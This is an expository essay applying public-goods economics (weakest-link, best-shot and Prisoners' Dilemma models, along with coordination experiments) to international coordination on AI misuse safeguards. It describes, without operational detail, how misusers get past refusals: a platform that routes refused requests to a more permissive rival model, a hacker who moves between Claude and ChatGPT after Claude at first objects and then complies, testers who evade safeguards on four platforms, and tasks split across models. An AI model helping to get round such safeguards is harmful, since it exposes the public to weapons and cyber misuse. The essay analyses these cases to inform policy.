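# Weakest-link public goods and international coordination on AI misuse safeguards

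## What AI misuse safeguards are and why they are a public good

AI misuse safeguards are the measures AI developers take to make their models harder to use for building weapons, breaking into computers or planning terrorist attacks. Each developer largely chooses its own safeguards, so someone whose request is refused by one model can try another. How well the rest of the world is protected may therefore depend on the developer with the weakest safeguards.

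In a case from May 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that bear on how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developer saw these scientists as customers who disliked refusals, and so built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned other AI companies and governments, but the operator was back within days. Before release, a later version of the software had to pass a test that it would fail if a sensitive request reached Claude instead of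 a more permissive model.

Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. It also does not name the competitor or report what the other model answered, so outsiders cannot tell how much switching models helped. But someone evidently thought avoiding one company's refusals was useful enough to make it a product feature.

OpenAI had a similar experience with a propaganda campaign. In October 2025 a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked its chatbot, ChatGPT, to help plan a covert effort to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on a campaign that was clearly the same one and had gone ahead anyway. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found traces of the campaign online, most of which had hardly any viewers.

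Whose standard, then, decides how safe everyone is: that of the developer that refuses, or that of the most permissive developer within reach?

### What counts as misuse

Anthropic sorts the misuse it finds into seven areas, which include fraud, surveillance and propaganda. This section focuses on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorist planning, where a single success can hurt a great many people. In one of Anthropic's weapons cases, a cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and came back to Claude within hours to find out why.

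The best-documented case of a cyberattacker moving between models comes from Mexico. Claims Journal (2026) reported findings by Gambit Security, an Israeli cybersecurity company, that a hacker took 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies over roughly a month, starting in December 2025. The hacker worked mainly with Claude, which objected at first but later complied, and turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems. Gambit says ChatGPT gave useful advice, while OpenAI says its tools refused the requests that broke its rules. Two of the bodies Gambit listed, the electoral institute and the state of Jalisco, say they found no breach.

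Attackers who use several models are no longer unusual. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described them as a growing share of the company's cases. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, lists a low-skilled attacker who ran a widespread campaign with several commercial services. This does not prove that refusals drove attackers from one model to the next, because people also combine tools that are good at different things.

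GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a covert test in spring 2026 that involved requests about terrorist planning on four leading AI platforms. The requests triggered safeguards such as refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, but the agency's testers got past them every time.

The line between misuse and legitimate use is blurred. Knowledge that helps someone make a virus more dangerous may also help someone else make a vaccine, and Anthropic concedes that it often struggles to tell the two apart. One buyer for the Russian defence industry asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, each mundane on its own. A developer that tries to catch such users will also refuse some honest ones, and these refusals are a large part of the downside of safeguards.

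### What safeguards consist of

A developer can add safeguards against misuse at several stages. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests. When it builds the model into a product, it can add classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Once the product is in use, the developer can watch for patterns of abuse, check identities, ban accounts and close its service to whole regions. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes stacking such measures as defence-in-depth, in which another layer may hold if one fails.

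If three layers of safeguards each missed one attempt in ten, and their failures were independent, only one attempt in a thousand would get through all three. Real failures are not so independent, and attackers can try again. In developers' own tests of models released up to July 2025, attackers who used inputs designed to get round safeguards succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. If every try had the same independent chance, that would mean a success rate of only about 7% per try. Account bans matter partly because they make each further try harder, even though a banned user can open a new account.

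A safeguard may also be worth having when it does not stop the user. Anthropic found a researcher who had spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Its classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher continued with the weakest ones, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help. Anthropic is assessing its own product, but the mechanism seems plausible. How much a safeguard protects depends partly on the quality of the help a refused person can still get elsewhere.

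### Hosted and open-weight models

Most of these measures work only while the developer controls the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can therefore log, filter or refuse any request, and if a new danger emerges, it can tighten the filter the same day or withdraw the model.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer, anyone can download and run. The developer can't see what users do with the downloaded model or take it back. Users can also change the model. Researchers have tried to make open-weight models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues cite work in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed the effect. Leaving the dangerous material out of the original training data seems to withstand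 further training better. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that a developer has no effective way to update the safeguards of a model it has already released. A mistake that the developer could fix in a hosted model therefore persists in an open-weight model for as long as people keep copies.

Open release benefits research, transparency and access, and hosting a model doesn't guarantee control over it. Thieves can steal a hosted model's parameters, and the platform in the chikungunya case repeatedly regained access to Claude. Still, developers can learn more about how a model is used when they host it. The campaign against Takaichi was part of a much wider Chinese programme of covert operations, which relied partly on open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen that its staff ran on their own machines. OpenAI learned of the campaign because one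 participant also brought the plan and the progress reports to ChatGPT. If that person had used only the local models, probably no AI company would have noticed the campaign.

### Who pays and who benefits

Developers are the first to pay for safeguards. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) points out that safeguards need continuous development and significant resources, since attackers keep finding new techniques. Safeguards also have a commercial cost. Bengio and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and usefulness, because programming skill is among the most valuable things a model can offer but also helps hackers. Models with safeguards refuse some honest users too. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with limits on a wide range of biological questions, and some of the people who run into those limits will be working on vaccines. A developer that refuses a customer's request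 may lose that customer, possibly to a rival that doesn't refuse.

Safeguards mostly benefit people other than the companies that build them. The files in the Mexican case related to some 195 million taxpayer records, and those taxpayers had no say in how strict Anthropic or OpenAI should be. Economists use the term externality for a cost or benefit that one party's action imposes on others who had no say in it. Lax safeguards impose such a cost on strangers, who pay nothing when strict safeguards protect them.

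Protection from misuse is also mostly a public good. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues set out the standard classification of goods, which depends on whether one party's use leaves less for others and whether anyone can keep others out. An oil reserve is a private good, because burning the oil uses it up and the owner can fence it off. Fish in the open ocean also run out, but nobody can fence them off. A satellite network can serve one more subscriber without leaving less for the rest, but its owner can cut off those who don't pay. A stable climate is a public good, because nobody can exclude anyone from it and one country's enjoyment of it takes nothing from another's.

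The public good here is the lower risk of attack. The safeguard itself is ordinary property, and a company can keep its classifier's design secret. But if that classifier prevents an epidemic, it also protects the company's competitors and their customers. Preventing a cyberattack on a single agency fits the definition of a public good somewhat less well because such an attack harms fewer people, although nobody knows beforehand who they will be.

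Public goods invite free riding, which means enjoying what others provide without contributing. Blomquist and colleagues apply this to AI, arguing that a company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so markets will tend to supply too little safety.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to add a strong safeguard to their model. Each safeguard costs the company that adds it $6 million. It also prevents some misuse, which is worth $4 million to each company because a disaster with any AI model would bring lawsuits, new regulation and public distrust on both. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, with A's result first.

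| | B adds a safeguard | B adds none |
|---|---|---|
| **A adds a safeguard** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A adds none** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B adds a safeguard, A gets 2 by adding one too (twice 4, less 6) and 4 by adding none. If B adds none, A loses 2 by adding one and gets 0 by adding none. Adding none is therefore A's dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. The same holds for B, so both companies add none and get 0 each. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone.

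Yet both would prefer the outcome in which each adds a safeguard and gets 2. A game in which everyone's dominant strategy leads to a result that is worse for everyone than another possible result is called a Prisoners' Dilemma. The name comes from a story about two prisoners who each gain by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent. The numbers in the table come from *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler 2003), which uses them for two governments that must each decide whether to strike at a terrorist group that threatens both.

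The table leaves out the safeguards' effect on the public, which is an externality. If each safeguard also spared the rest of the world $20 million in damage, the companies' failure to act would cost the public $40 million, but the figures in the table would stay the same.

Companies do build some safeguards despite the incentive to free ride. At least 12 had published safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year before, according to Bengio and colleagues. These frameworks are statements of plans, so the count is limited evidence of actual safeguards, but the example can be adjusted to include real ones. Suppose a safeguard brings its owner a further $3 million that it shares with nobody, say from business clients who want a careful supplier. Acting alone now yields $1 million instead of −$2 million, acting together yields $5 million, and adding a safeguard becomes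 the dominant strategy. Free riding is therefore a reason to expect too little protection, but not necessarily none. The size of the shortfall depends on how much of the benefit a company can keep for itself.

The example also assumes that a safeguard at only one company still provides the full $4 million benefit to each company. If a refused user switches to the other company's model, the safeguard may do almost no good. The lowest standard would then set the level of protection for everyone, which is the weakest-link rule.

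### Why the economics of terrorism is relevant

Economists who study terrorism have worked on a similar problem for decades. Many governments face an adversary who can cross borders, each government decides on its own defences, and some defend themselves much better than others. Todd Sandler observes that a society has to protect itself everywhere, while terrorists can concentrate on one vulnerable point, and that governments value their autonomy in security so highly that they seldom coordinate. What one government does at its airports can help or harm another country's citizens, which is a cross-border externality. Much of this description also applies to AI, with developers in the place of governments and models in the place of airports. The economists cited most often below are Sandler; Walter Enders, who worked with him on the statistics of terrorist attacks; and Jack Hirshleifer, who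 analysed how separate contributions to a public good combine. Terrorism does differ from AI misuse. Sandler counts an act as terrorism only if it has a political aim, which would exclude a hacker who steals data for money. The networks he describes also pool their training, funds and people, while many of those who misuse AI have nothing to do with one another. Even so, a person acting alone can try a second model after the first one refuses.

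## How separate safety efforts combine, and why the lowest one can stay too low

Whether one careless developer can undo the work of the careful ones depends on how their efforts combine. Economists describe this with an aggregation rule, which specifies how separate contributions determine the amount of a public good everyone gets. They traditionally assumed that contributions add up. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that many public goods do not work that way, and analysed two extreme alternatives, in which only the smallest or only the largest contribution counts.

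### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Let x_i be the contribution of party i, and X the level of the public good that everyone enjoys. Under the traditional rule,

X = x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n

Cuts in greenhouse gases combine in this way, because a tonne avoided in one country does as much for the climate as a tonne avoided in another. For a weakest-link good,

X = min(x_1, x_2, …, x_n)

Hirshleifer's example was flood control. If each landowner on a low island keeps up one stretch of the dyke, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the neighbours have built theirs. For a best-shot good,

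X = max(x_1, x_2, …, x_n)

If one country deflects an asteroid, it saves everybody, and a second country's smaller rocket adds nothing.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian points out that builders' efforts to protect a city can combine in three ways. If safety depends on the overall strength of the wall, their efforts add up. If attackers climb over at the lowest point, the least effort by any builder determines how safe the city is. If the city has several walls, only the highest one may count.

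Many goods lie somewhere between the sum and the weakest link. The smallest contribution counts most, but larger ones still help. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, describe these weaker-link goods with a constant-elasticity function:

X = (β_1·x_1^ρ + β_2·x_2^ρ + … + β_n·x_n^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each β is the weight of one party, and ρ (rho) sets how well a large contribution can make up for a small one. When ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted sum. When ρ is negative, small contributions keep X low, and X approaches the smallest contribution as ρ goes to minus infinity. X approaches the largest contribution as ρ goes to plus infinity.

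Suppose three developers protect their models at levels 3, 5 and 8, and each has a weight of one third. With ρ = 1, X is their average, 5.3. With ρ = −1 it is 4.6, with ρ = −5 it is 3.7, and at the weakest-link extreme it is 3. The value of ρ also determines whose improvement raises X most. At ρ = −1, raising the lowest developer from 3 to 4 increases X by 0.66, while raising the highest from 8 to 9 increases it by only 0.10. At the weakest-link extreme, raising the highest developer's level doesn't change X at all.

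Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, describes the same intermediate cases more simply. He ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Equal weights produce a sum, while a weight of one on the smallest contribution and zero on the rest produces a weakest link. Weights that decline from the smallest contribution to the largest produce something in between.

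AI safeguards are probably a weaker-link good. The weakest-link formula would fit exactly if every refused user could switch effortlessly to an equally capable model with looser safeguards. In practice, the user has to find that model, and it may be worse at the task. Because models differ in capability, x_i should measure how well the world is protected against misuse of model i, rather than how often the model refuses. A model too weak to help anyone build a weapon can answer every question without making the world less safe.

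Still, the pure weakest-link case is a good place to start because it is simple enough to solve by hand and has a problem that has little to do with free riding.

### The two companies again

In the earlier example of companies A and B, each safeguard cost its owner $6 million and was worth $4 million to each company. Now suppose that misusers simply move to whichever model has no safeguard. One safeguard alone then achieves nothing, but two together still bring each company $8 million. The results, in millions of dollars with A's first, are:

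| | B adds a safeguard | B adds none |
|---|---|---|
| **A adds a safeguard** | 2, 2 | −6, 0 |
| **A adds none** | 0, −6 | 0, 0 |

If B adds a safeguard, A should add one too, because it then gains $2 million instead of nothing. If B adds none, A should add none either, since it would spend $6 million for no benefit. So adding none is no longer a dominant strategy, and the game has two Nash equilibria, one where both companies add a safeguard and one where neither does. A can't free ride any more, because B's safeguard does nothing for A unless A adds its own. But A now has to consider whether B will add one. On average, adding a safeguard pays off for A only if A thinks B is at least 75% likely to do the same.

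Effort usually comes in degrees, so let each of n parties choose any level x_i from zero up to some maximum. Each unit of the public good is worth b to every party, each unit of effort costs its owner c, and b is greater than c. Party i then gets

b·min(x_1, …, x_n) − c·x_i

Let m be the lowest effort level among the other parties. If party i's effort is below m, it is the minimum, so each extra unit raises i's payoff by b − c and i should increase its effort. Above m, each extra unit lowers i's payoff by c without raising the minimum, so i should reduce its effort. Party i's best choice is therefore m.

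Any level of safety effort is therefore a Nash equilibrium if all parties choose it. Unequal levels are never an equilibrium, because a party above the minimum gains nothing from the extra effort and could save money by dropping to the minimum.

Some of these equilibria are much better than others. When everyone chooses level x, each party gets (b − c)·x, which rises with x. Economists call such equilibria Pareto-ranked, because moving from a lower one to a higher one makes everyone better off.

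Parties can still end up at the low level because going high is risky. Suppose each party chooses either a high or a low level. Going high is worthwhile on average only if the chance that every other party also goes high is at least c/b. For the two companies, c is 6 and b is 8, which gives the 75% above. With twelve companies and the same payoffs, each would have to be more than 97% sure that each of the other eleven would go high, if it treated their choices as independent.

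Hirshleifer expected the parties to find the best equilibrium anyway, since all of them prefer it. Varian also thinks this is the natural outcome, and his argument is stronger when parties act in turn and can see what the others have done. The second party will match the first, up to the level it wants for itself, so the first can safely choose a high level. A company whose rivals can inspect its safeguards is closer to this situation than one that keeps them secret. But a filter is less reassuring than a finished dyke, because a company can quietly loosen it later.

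Cornes and Hartley are more sceptical that people settle on whichever equilibrium is best for all. They look at weaker-link goods, which have only one equilibrium under standard assumptions about preferences, and follow that equilibrium as ρ falls towards the weakest-link limit. It typically does not end up at the best of the weakest-link equilibria. They also note that experiments have not supported the idea that people settle on the best one.

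### When the parties want different levels

So far every party has wanted the same thing. Now suppose protection has diminishing returns, and three parties would choose levels 3, 5 and 8 if each could set one level for everyone and had to pay its own share. Cornes and Hartley prove that the equilibria are then exactly the common levels from zero up to the lowest preferred level, which here is 3.

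No common level above 3 can last. At a common level of 5, the party that wants 3 gains by dropping to 3, and the others then save money by doing the same. At a common level of 3, the other two would like more protection, but neither can get it by spending more, because the least demanding party still sets the minimum. If the parties mistrust each other, they may not even reach 3.

To put figures on the loss, let party i's payoff be a_i·X − X²/2 − x_i, in millions of dollars, where a_i measures how much the party values protection. Values of 4, 6 and 9 give the three parties' preferred levels of 3, 5 and 8. If everyone moved from 3 to 5, the party that prefers 3 would lose $2 million, while the other two would gain $2 million and $8 million. The group would gain $8 million overall, but no party can achieve this alone. The two that gain could pay the third to accept the higher level, which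 is one argument for international aid.

Varian states the same result in terms of benefits and costs. Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of safety for everyone. Under the sum rule, in his model, the party with the highest ratio makes all the effort and everyone else free rides. If costs differ between parties, adding a party can therefore make the system safer under the sum rule, because the newcomer might have unusually low costs, but less safe under the weakest-link rule, because its costs might be unusually high. By this logic, each new developer of a capable model increases the chance of a very low standard.

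Varian finds that if all the parties are identical, the best weakest-link equilibrium has no shortfall, however many parties there are. Each extra level costs every party c and brings every party b, so an increase that is worthwhile for one is worthwhile for the group. But Varian's group includes everyone who benefits, while AI companies are only a small part of the public that their safeguards protect. Even if all the companies reached the level that is best for them, it could be well below the best level for everyone else.

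### Mistrust, low stakes and lack of means

A minimum can be low for at least three reasons, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing about the others.

When the problem is mistrust, all parties would prefer a higher common level, but each doubts that the others will go along. They need reassurance, such as pledges, inspections or a record of past behaviour. Blomquist and colleagues describe states that hesitate to invest in AI safety because they fear that strategic competitors will put the resources into offensive AI instead. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, but it may not be one. If a state would invest once it was sure its competitors would too, its problem is mistrust. If it would still rather build offensive AI, reassurance won't help.

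If the party with the weakest safeguards has low stakes, it gains too little from protection to want more. A company may expect the damage from misuse to fall on strangers. It may even profit from low standards, as the platform in the chikungunya case did when it got around another company's refusals. Pledges from the rest of the industry won't persuade such a company to do more. It needs a different incentive, such as the threat of a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a market.

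A party that lacks the means would like more protection but can't afford it or doesn't know how to provide it. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the expertise to develop and apply AI safety knowledge is concentrated in certain institutions and regions. Fining a developer without that expertise would leave it with less money and wouldn't improve its skills. Giving it money, training or a ready-made classifier would help more.

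Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, study a version of the game in which each party's costs are private information. They find that lower expected costs for even one party benefit everyone. Technology transfer and non-binding talk can both make the parties substantially better off, but transfers can be futile if the costs do not meet a certain regularity condition, and talk can be useless if the available messages are too crude.

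Outsiders see only the low standard, so they can easily mistake one cause for another. A small benefit lowers Varian's ratio just as a large cost does. It helps to ask what would lead the party to raise its standard. If it would do so once everyone else did, the cause is mistrust. If it would do so only if given the tools, it lacks means. If it would not do so in either case, it has too little at stake. More than one of these causes may well apply to the same developer.

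Varian's analysis of liability shows that the details of a remedy also matter. Suppose the law makes one party compensate the other for any failure, however careful the first party was. The second party then loses its reason to take care, because it is compensated either way. This may do no harm under the sum rule, since the first party can do all the work, but under the weakest-link rule the second party's neglect lowers the level of safety for both.

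Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule for weakest-link goods, under which a party pays damages only if its effort fell below a standard of care. Each party then wants to meet the standard as long as the others do. The standard also gives everyone the same level to aim at, which reduces mistrust. The rule works only on parties under a court's jurisdiction.

None of these remedies improves an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because the developer chooses x_i once, at release.

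### What happens in the laboratory

The theory doesn't determine which of the many equilibria people will reach, so economists have had volunteers play these games for money. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three simple rules. Theory predicts the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods. The results strongly confirmed this when players moved in turn, but when players chose at the same time, by sealed bid, their choices only partly approached the theoretical ideal.

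These games had two players, however. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt note in *Leadership in a Weak-Link Game* that Hirshleifer's optimism about weakest links also holds up well with three players, but not in larger groups.

The classic demonstration is van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's (1990) *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, in which each member of a group of 14 to 16 people repeatedly chose a whole number from 1 to 7. Each player's earnings depended on their own number and the lowest number in the group. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* describes the experiment and uses the same game with every payoff 40 cents lower. In his version, each step up in the group's lowest number earns everyone 20 cents, and each step up in a player's own number costs that player 10 cents. Each player gets 90 cents if all choose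 7 and 30 cents if all choose 1, but someone who chooses 7 when another player chooses 1 loses 30 cents.

In all seven of the large groups, the lowest number was 1 in every round after the third. Of 14 pairs who played together throughout, 12 reached 7. Weber gathered the results of several studies that used variants of this game, and reports the lowest choice in each group in the fifth round:

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
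|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Once a group fell to the lowest effort level, it stayed there. The c/b condition explains much of this pattern. Here b is twice c, so choosing 7 over 1 makes sense only if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is at least one half. A player in a pair therefore needs to be about 50% sure that the other player will choose 7, while a player in a group of 15 needs to be about 95% sure of each of the other 14.

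The collapse was a nearly pure case of mistrust. All the players faced the same payoffs and had the means to choose 7, so neither low stakes nor lack of means can explain it. AI companies have some advantages over these volunteers, because they can talk to each other, publish what they do and hire outside inspectors. But they don't all want the same level of protection, and they can't see each other's safeguards as clearly as the players could see a number on a board.

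Weber also found a way to get large groups to cooperate. In five groups that started with all 12 players, the lowest number never settled above 1. Other groups started with two players and grew gradually to 12. When the newcomers had seen the results of all the earlier rounds, several of these groups held on to higher levels, in some cases even 7. Groups whose newcomers had not seen those results failed like the ones that started large.

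This suggests starting with a few developers that trust each other, then letting in others who know the group's record. But developers that have yet to join an agreement still affect the world's protection, because misusers can go to them in the meantime, whereas people waiting to join Weber's game had no effect on the lowest number.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows exactly how strong a safeguard must be to stop a determined attacker. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, tested how such uncertainty affects groups of ten, using 580 university students in Vienna. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The first ten tokens a student contributed cost €0.10 each and the rest cost €0.50 each, while every contributed token returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, each member lost €15. The weakest-link rule required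 every member to reach the threshold individually, while the sum rule counted only the group's total.

Some groups knew the threshold and others knew only the range it lay in. Before they chose, the members told each other, without any obligation, how much they would contribute. The average chances of reaching the threshold were:

| | Known threshold | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
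| **Weakest link** (tokens per person) | 90% (15) | 46% (14–16) | 15% (10–20) |
| **Sum** (tokens per group) | 60% (150) | 74% (140–160) | 50% (100–200) |

With a known threshold, the weakest-link groups did better than the sum groups, since everyone knew that 15 was the number to choose and that nobody else could make up for a shortfall. The weakest-link groups did much worse when the threshold was uncertain, while the sum groups' results did not change by a statistically significant amount. However, in earlier experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, success under the sum rule fell from 80% to 7% when the threshold became uncertain, so the effect of uncertainty under that rule is unsettled.

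The weakest-link result is striking because average contributions hardly changed. Nobody gave fewer than 10 tokens when the threshold was known, but 5% of the students gave nothing under the wide range of possible thresholds. At that rate, a random group of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one person who gives nothing, and 40% of the groups did have a member who gave too little for any possible threshold. An industry survey that reported only average spending on safeguards would miss these very low contributions.

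The pledges helped a good deal, most of all when the students knew the threshold. In a round without them, only 30% of the weakest-link groups reached a known threshold, and the average chance of success with the wide range was 2%.

These results support a precise common standard, but the students' target was high enough to work, and a regulator's may not be. If regulators set a standard at 15 and attackers can get past anything below 18, every developer can comply and still fail. The students also bore the loss themselves, while much of the harm from AI misuse falls on people outside the industry, so developers' low stakes would add to the problem.

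### Which rule authors have applied to AI

Researchers disagree about which of these categories AI safety belongs in, partly because they have different dangers in mind. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the long-term effects of AI, used a list of five types of public good by Scott Barrett, who studies international cooperation. Three of them are the sum, the weakest link and the best shot under slightly different names. The other two are mutual restraint, where countries provide a good by not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons, and coordination, where they all need to do the same thing, such as adopting one standard for oil tankers.

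AI Impacts considers governments that develop AI far more capable than any human. It classes the technical problem of making such a system safe as a best-shot good, like asteroid defence, which is often in some country's interest to provide alone. The political danger is that the first country to develop such AI keeps the benefits for itself, or that countries neglect safety in a race to develop it. AI Impacts classes protection against a grab for the benefits as mutual restraint, with the taboo on using nuclear weapons as a model. It does not class any part of the problem as a weakest link.

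Mutual restraint is much like a weakest link, because if every country but one holds back, that one country can still do the damage. In Barrett's list, the two differ in that mutual restraint needs no financing, while weakest-link goods such as the eradication of a disease sometimes do. Misuse safeguards include both kinds. A developer can withhold a dangerous open-weight model through restraint alone, even if it gives up some revenue, but monitoring millions of users takes staff, software and money.

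Nearly a decade later, Blomquist and colleagues applied three of the rules to different parts of AI safety. They treat standards for safety assessment as a joint effort that needs broad participation, partly because developers might otherwise move to places with lighter regulation. They treat breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended) as best shots. They apply the weakest-link rule to basic safety capabilities and monitoring, which they want in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI. They compare this to disease surveillance, because an outbreak in one country can spread to all the others.

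For misuse, this division seems right to me only if we separate inventing a safeguard from using it.

One company can invent a better classifier for everyone, so the invention is a best-shot public good. But protection still depends on the companies that don't install it.

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that a system of many interacting AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, may be only as secure as its least secure component. One server that offers agents a tampered tool can compromise every agent that connects to it. They conclude that compliance by major companies is not enough. Regulators usually concentrate on the few most influential firms, but under a weakest-link rule that strategy leaves the system exposed to failures at other firms. They also doubt that voluntary frameworks will provide adequate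 protection.

Blomquist and colleagues worry about nearly the opposite mistake, that making everyone responsible for AI safety may let the leading developers and states escape the responsibility that comes with their power.

How far these positions conflict depends on ρ. If misuse safeguards were a pure weakest-link good, a leading company would achieve nothing by exceeding the safeguards of the laxest one. If they are a weaker-link good, its extra effort still helps, though less than the same improvement by the laxest company would. Under either rule, a highly capable model with poor safeguards would itself become the weakest link, so the leading companies have to keep their standards up even if that isn't enough on its own.

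The argument from interacting agents also applies only partly to misuse. A tampered server harms the agents that connect to it even if nobody is looking for a weak point, but a model with weak safeguards lowers the world's protection against misuse only if misusers find it, can use it and get good enough help from it.

Even the weakest-link formula, which rates each model separately and takes the lowest score, may overstate how safe everyone is. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can split a task between two models to do harm that neither could do alone. A capable model that refuses harmful requests does the difficult steps that look innocent, and a weaker, more permissive model does the easy steps that are openly malicious.

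Whether voluntary frameworks can raise the lowest safety effort depends on why it is low. Non-binding pledges tripled the success rate of the weakest-link groups in Vienna when everyone knew the threshold, so they may help a lot when developers merely mistrust each other. They are much less likely to change a developer that earns money from customers others refuse.

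## How protecting one target moves attacks to another

Under the weakest-link rule, a party that does more than the laxest one wastes money but harms nobody. Defence against terrorism, however, can harm others: if one country fortifies its airports, terrorists may attack its neighbour instead. Economists who study terrorism therefore worry about countries defending themselves too much as well as too little. Which worry applies to AI depends on who is harmed when a misuser switches to a laxer model.

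### The race to be the harder target

Sandler imagines two countries that face the same terrorist group. Each can leave its targets as they are or harden them, which means making an attack more difficult or less likely to succeed. Hardening brings a gain of 6 to the country that does it and a loss of 4 to each country. The hardening country's loss covers its spending and the risk that terrorists attack its citizens abroad instead. The other country's loss is the expected damage from deflection, which happens when terrorists avoid a hardened target and attack a softer one with a different victim.

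| | B hardens | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A hardens** | −2, −2 | 2, −4 |
| **A does not** | −4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If B hardens, A gets −2 if it hardens too and −4 if it doesn't. If B doesn't harden, A gets 2 if it hardens and 0 if it doesn't. Hardening is the dominant strategy for both, so each ends up with 6 − 4 − 4 = −2, although both would get 0 if neither hardened. This is a Prisoners' Dilemma in which countries protect themselves too much, as in an arms race, and Sandler expects more waste as the number of countries grows.

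Real defences also stop some attacks altogether. *National Responses to Transnational Terrorism* (Jensen, 2012) models both effects. In the model, terrorists make one attempt, which does damage D if it succeeds. A country can pay C to cut the chance of success on its soil from 1 to p. The terrorists attack the less protected country, or pick one at random if both are equally protected.

Suppose C is 10, p is one half and D is 30. If neither country invests, each expects to lose 15. If only one invests, it loses the 10 it spends, while its neighbour loses 30. Both therefore invest, and each expects to lose 10 in spending plus 7.5 in damage, or 17.5 in total. In this model, the two countries overspend when D is between 2C and 2C/(1 − p), which here means between 20 and 40. Above 40, the reduction in expected damage exceeds the spending, so self-interest leads both countries to the right choice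 on the most serious threats.

Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2009), in *The Interplay Between Preemptive and Defensive Counterterrorism Measures*, take the opposite extreme, where defence only moves attacks around. If the terrorists have no favourite target, a country's chance of being the victim equals the other country's share of total defence. Two identical countries then each choose a defence level of

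a = T(θ − δ) / 4c

where T is the overall threat, c is the cost of a unit of defence, θ is how much a country minds damage at home, and δ is how much it minds the damage it suffers when the attack happens abroad. With T = 100, θ = 1, δ = 0 and c = 1, each country spends 25. Each still faces a 50% chance of being the victim, so the 50 they spend between them achieves nothing, and the best joint level of defence is zero. If δ rises to 0.5, because each country has many citizens and businesses in the other, spending falls by half.

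*Defending Multiple Terrorist Targets* (Lee, 2013) models many identical targets facing a terrorist who attacks the weakest, so each target wants to be slightly better protected than the next. No fixed level of protection is stable, and in equilibrium the targets choose their levels at random. They face fewer attacks than they would if they coordinated, but they overspend on protection. Lee proposes a contract to share the victim's losses, which removes the reason to push an attack onto someone else. The contract works less well if nobody can verify the intended target of a failed attack, and Lee expects this problem to be worse between sovereign states than between private parties.

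The race also requires that attackers can see which target is weak. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, give the example of burglar alarms. An alarm with a sign outside sends the burglar to another house, but a hidden alarm wired to the police station doesn't, and it may discourage burglars from the whole neighbourhood if they know some houses have one.

### Going after the attackers instead

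Governments can also attack the terrorist group itself, for instance by destroying its camps, freezing its money or arresting its members. Such pre-emption protects every country the group threatens. Sandler's version is the game behind the earlier example of two AI companies: a strike is worth 4 to each country and costs the one that carries it out 6. Hardening and pre-emption are both Prisoners' Dilemmas, but they fail in opposite directions:

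| | Hardening | Pre-emption |
|---|---|---|
| **Who gains when one country acts** | That country | Both countries |
| **Who pays** | Both countries | The country that acts |
| **Dominant strategy** | Act | Do nothing |
| **What each country ends up with** | −2 | 0 |
| **What each could have had** | 0 | 2 |

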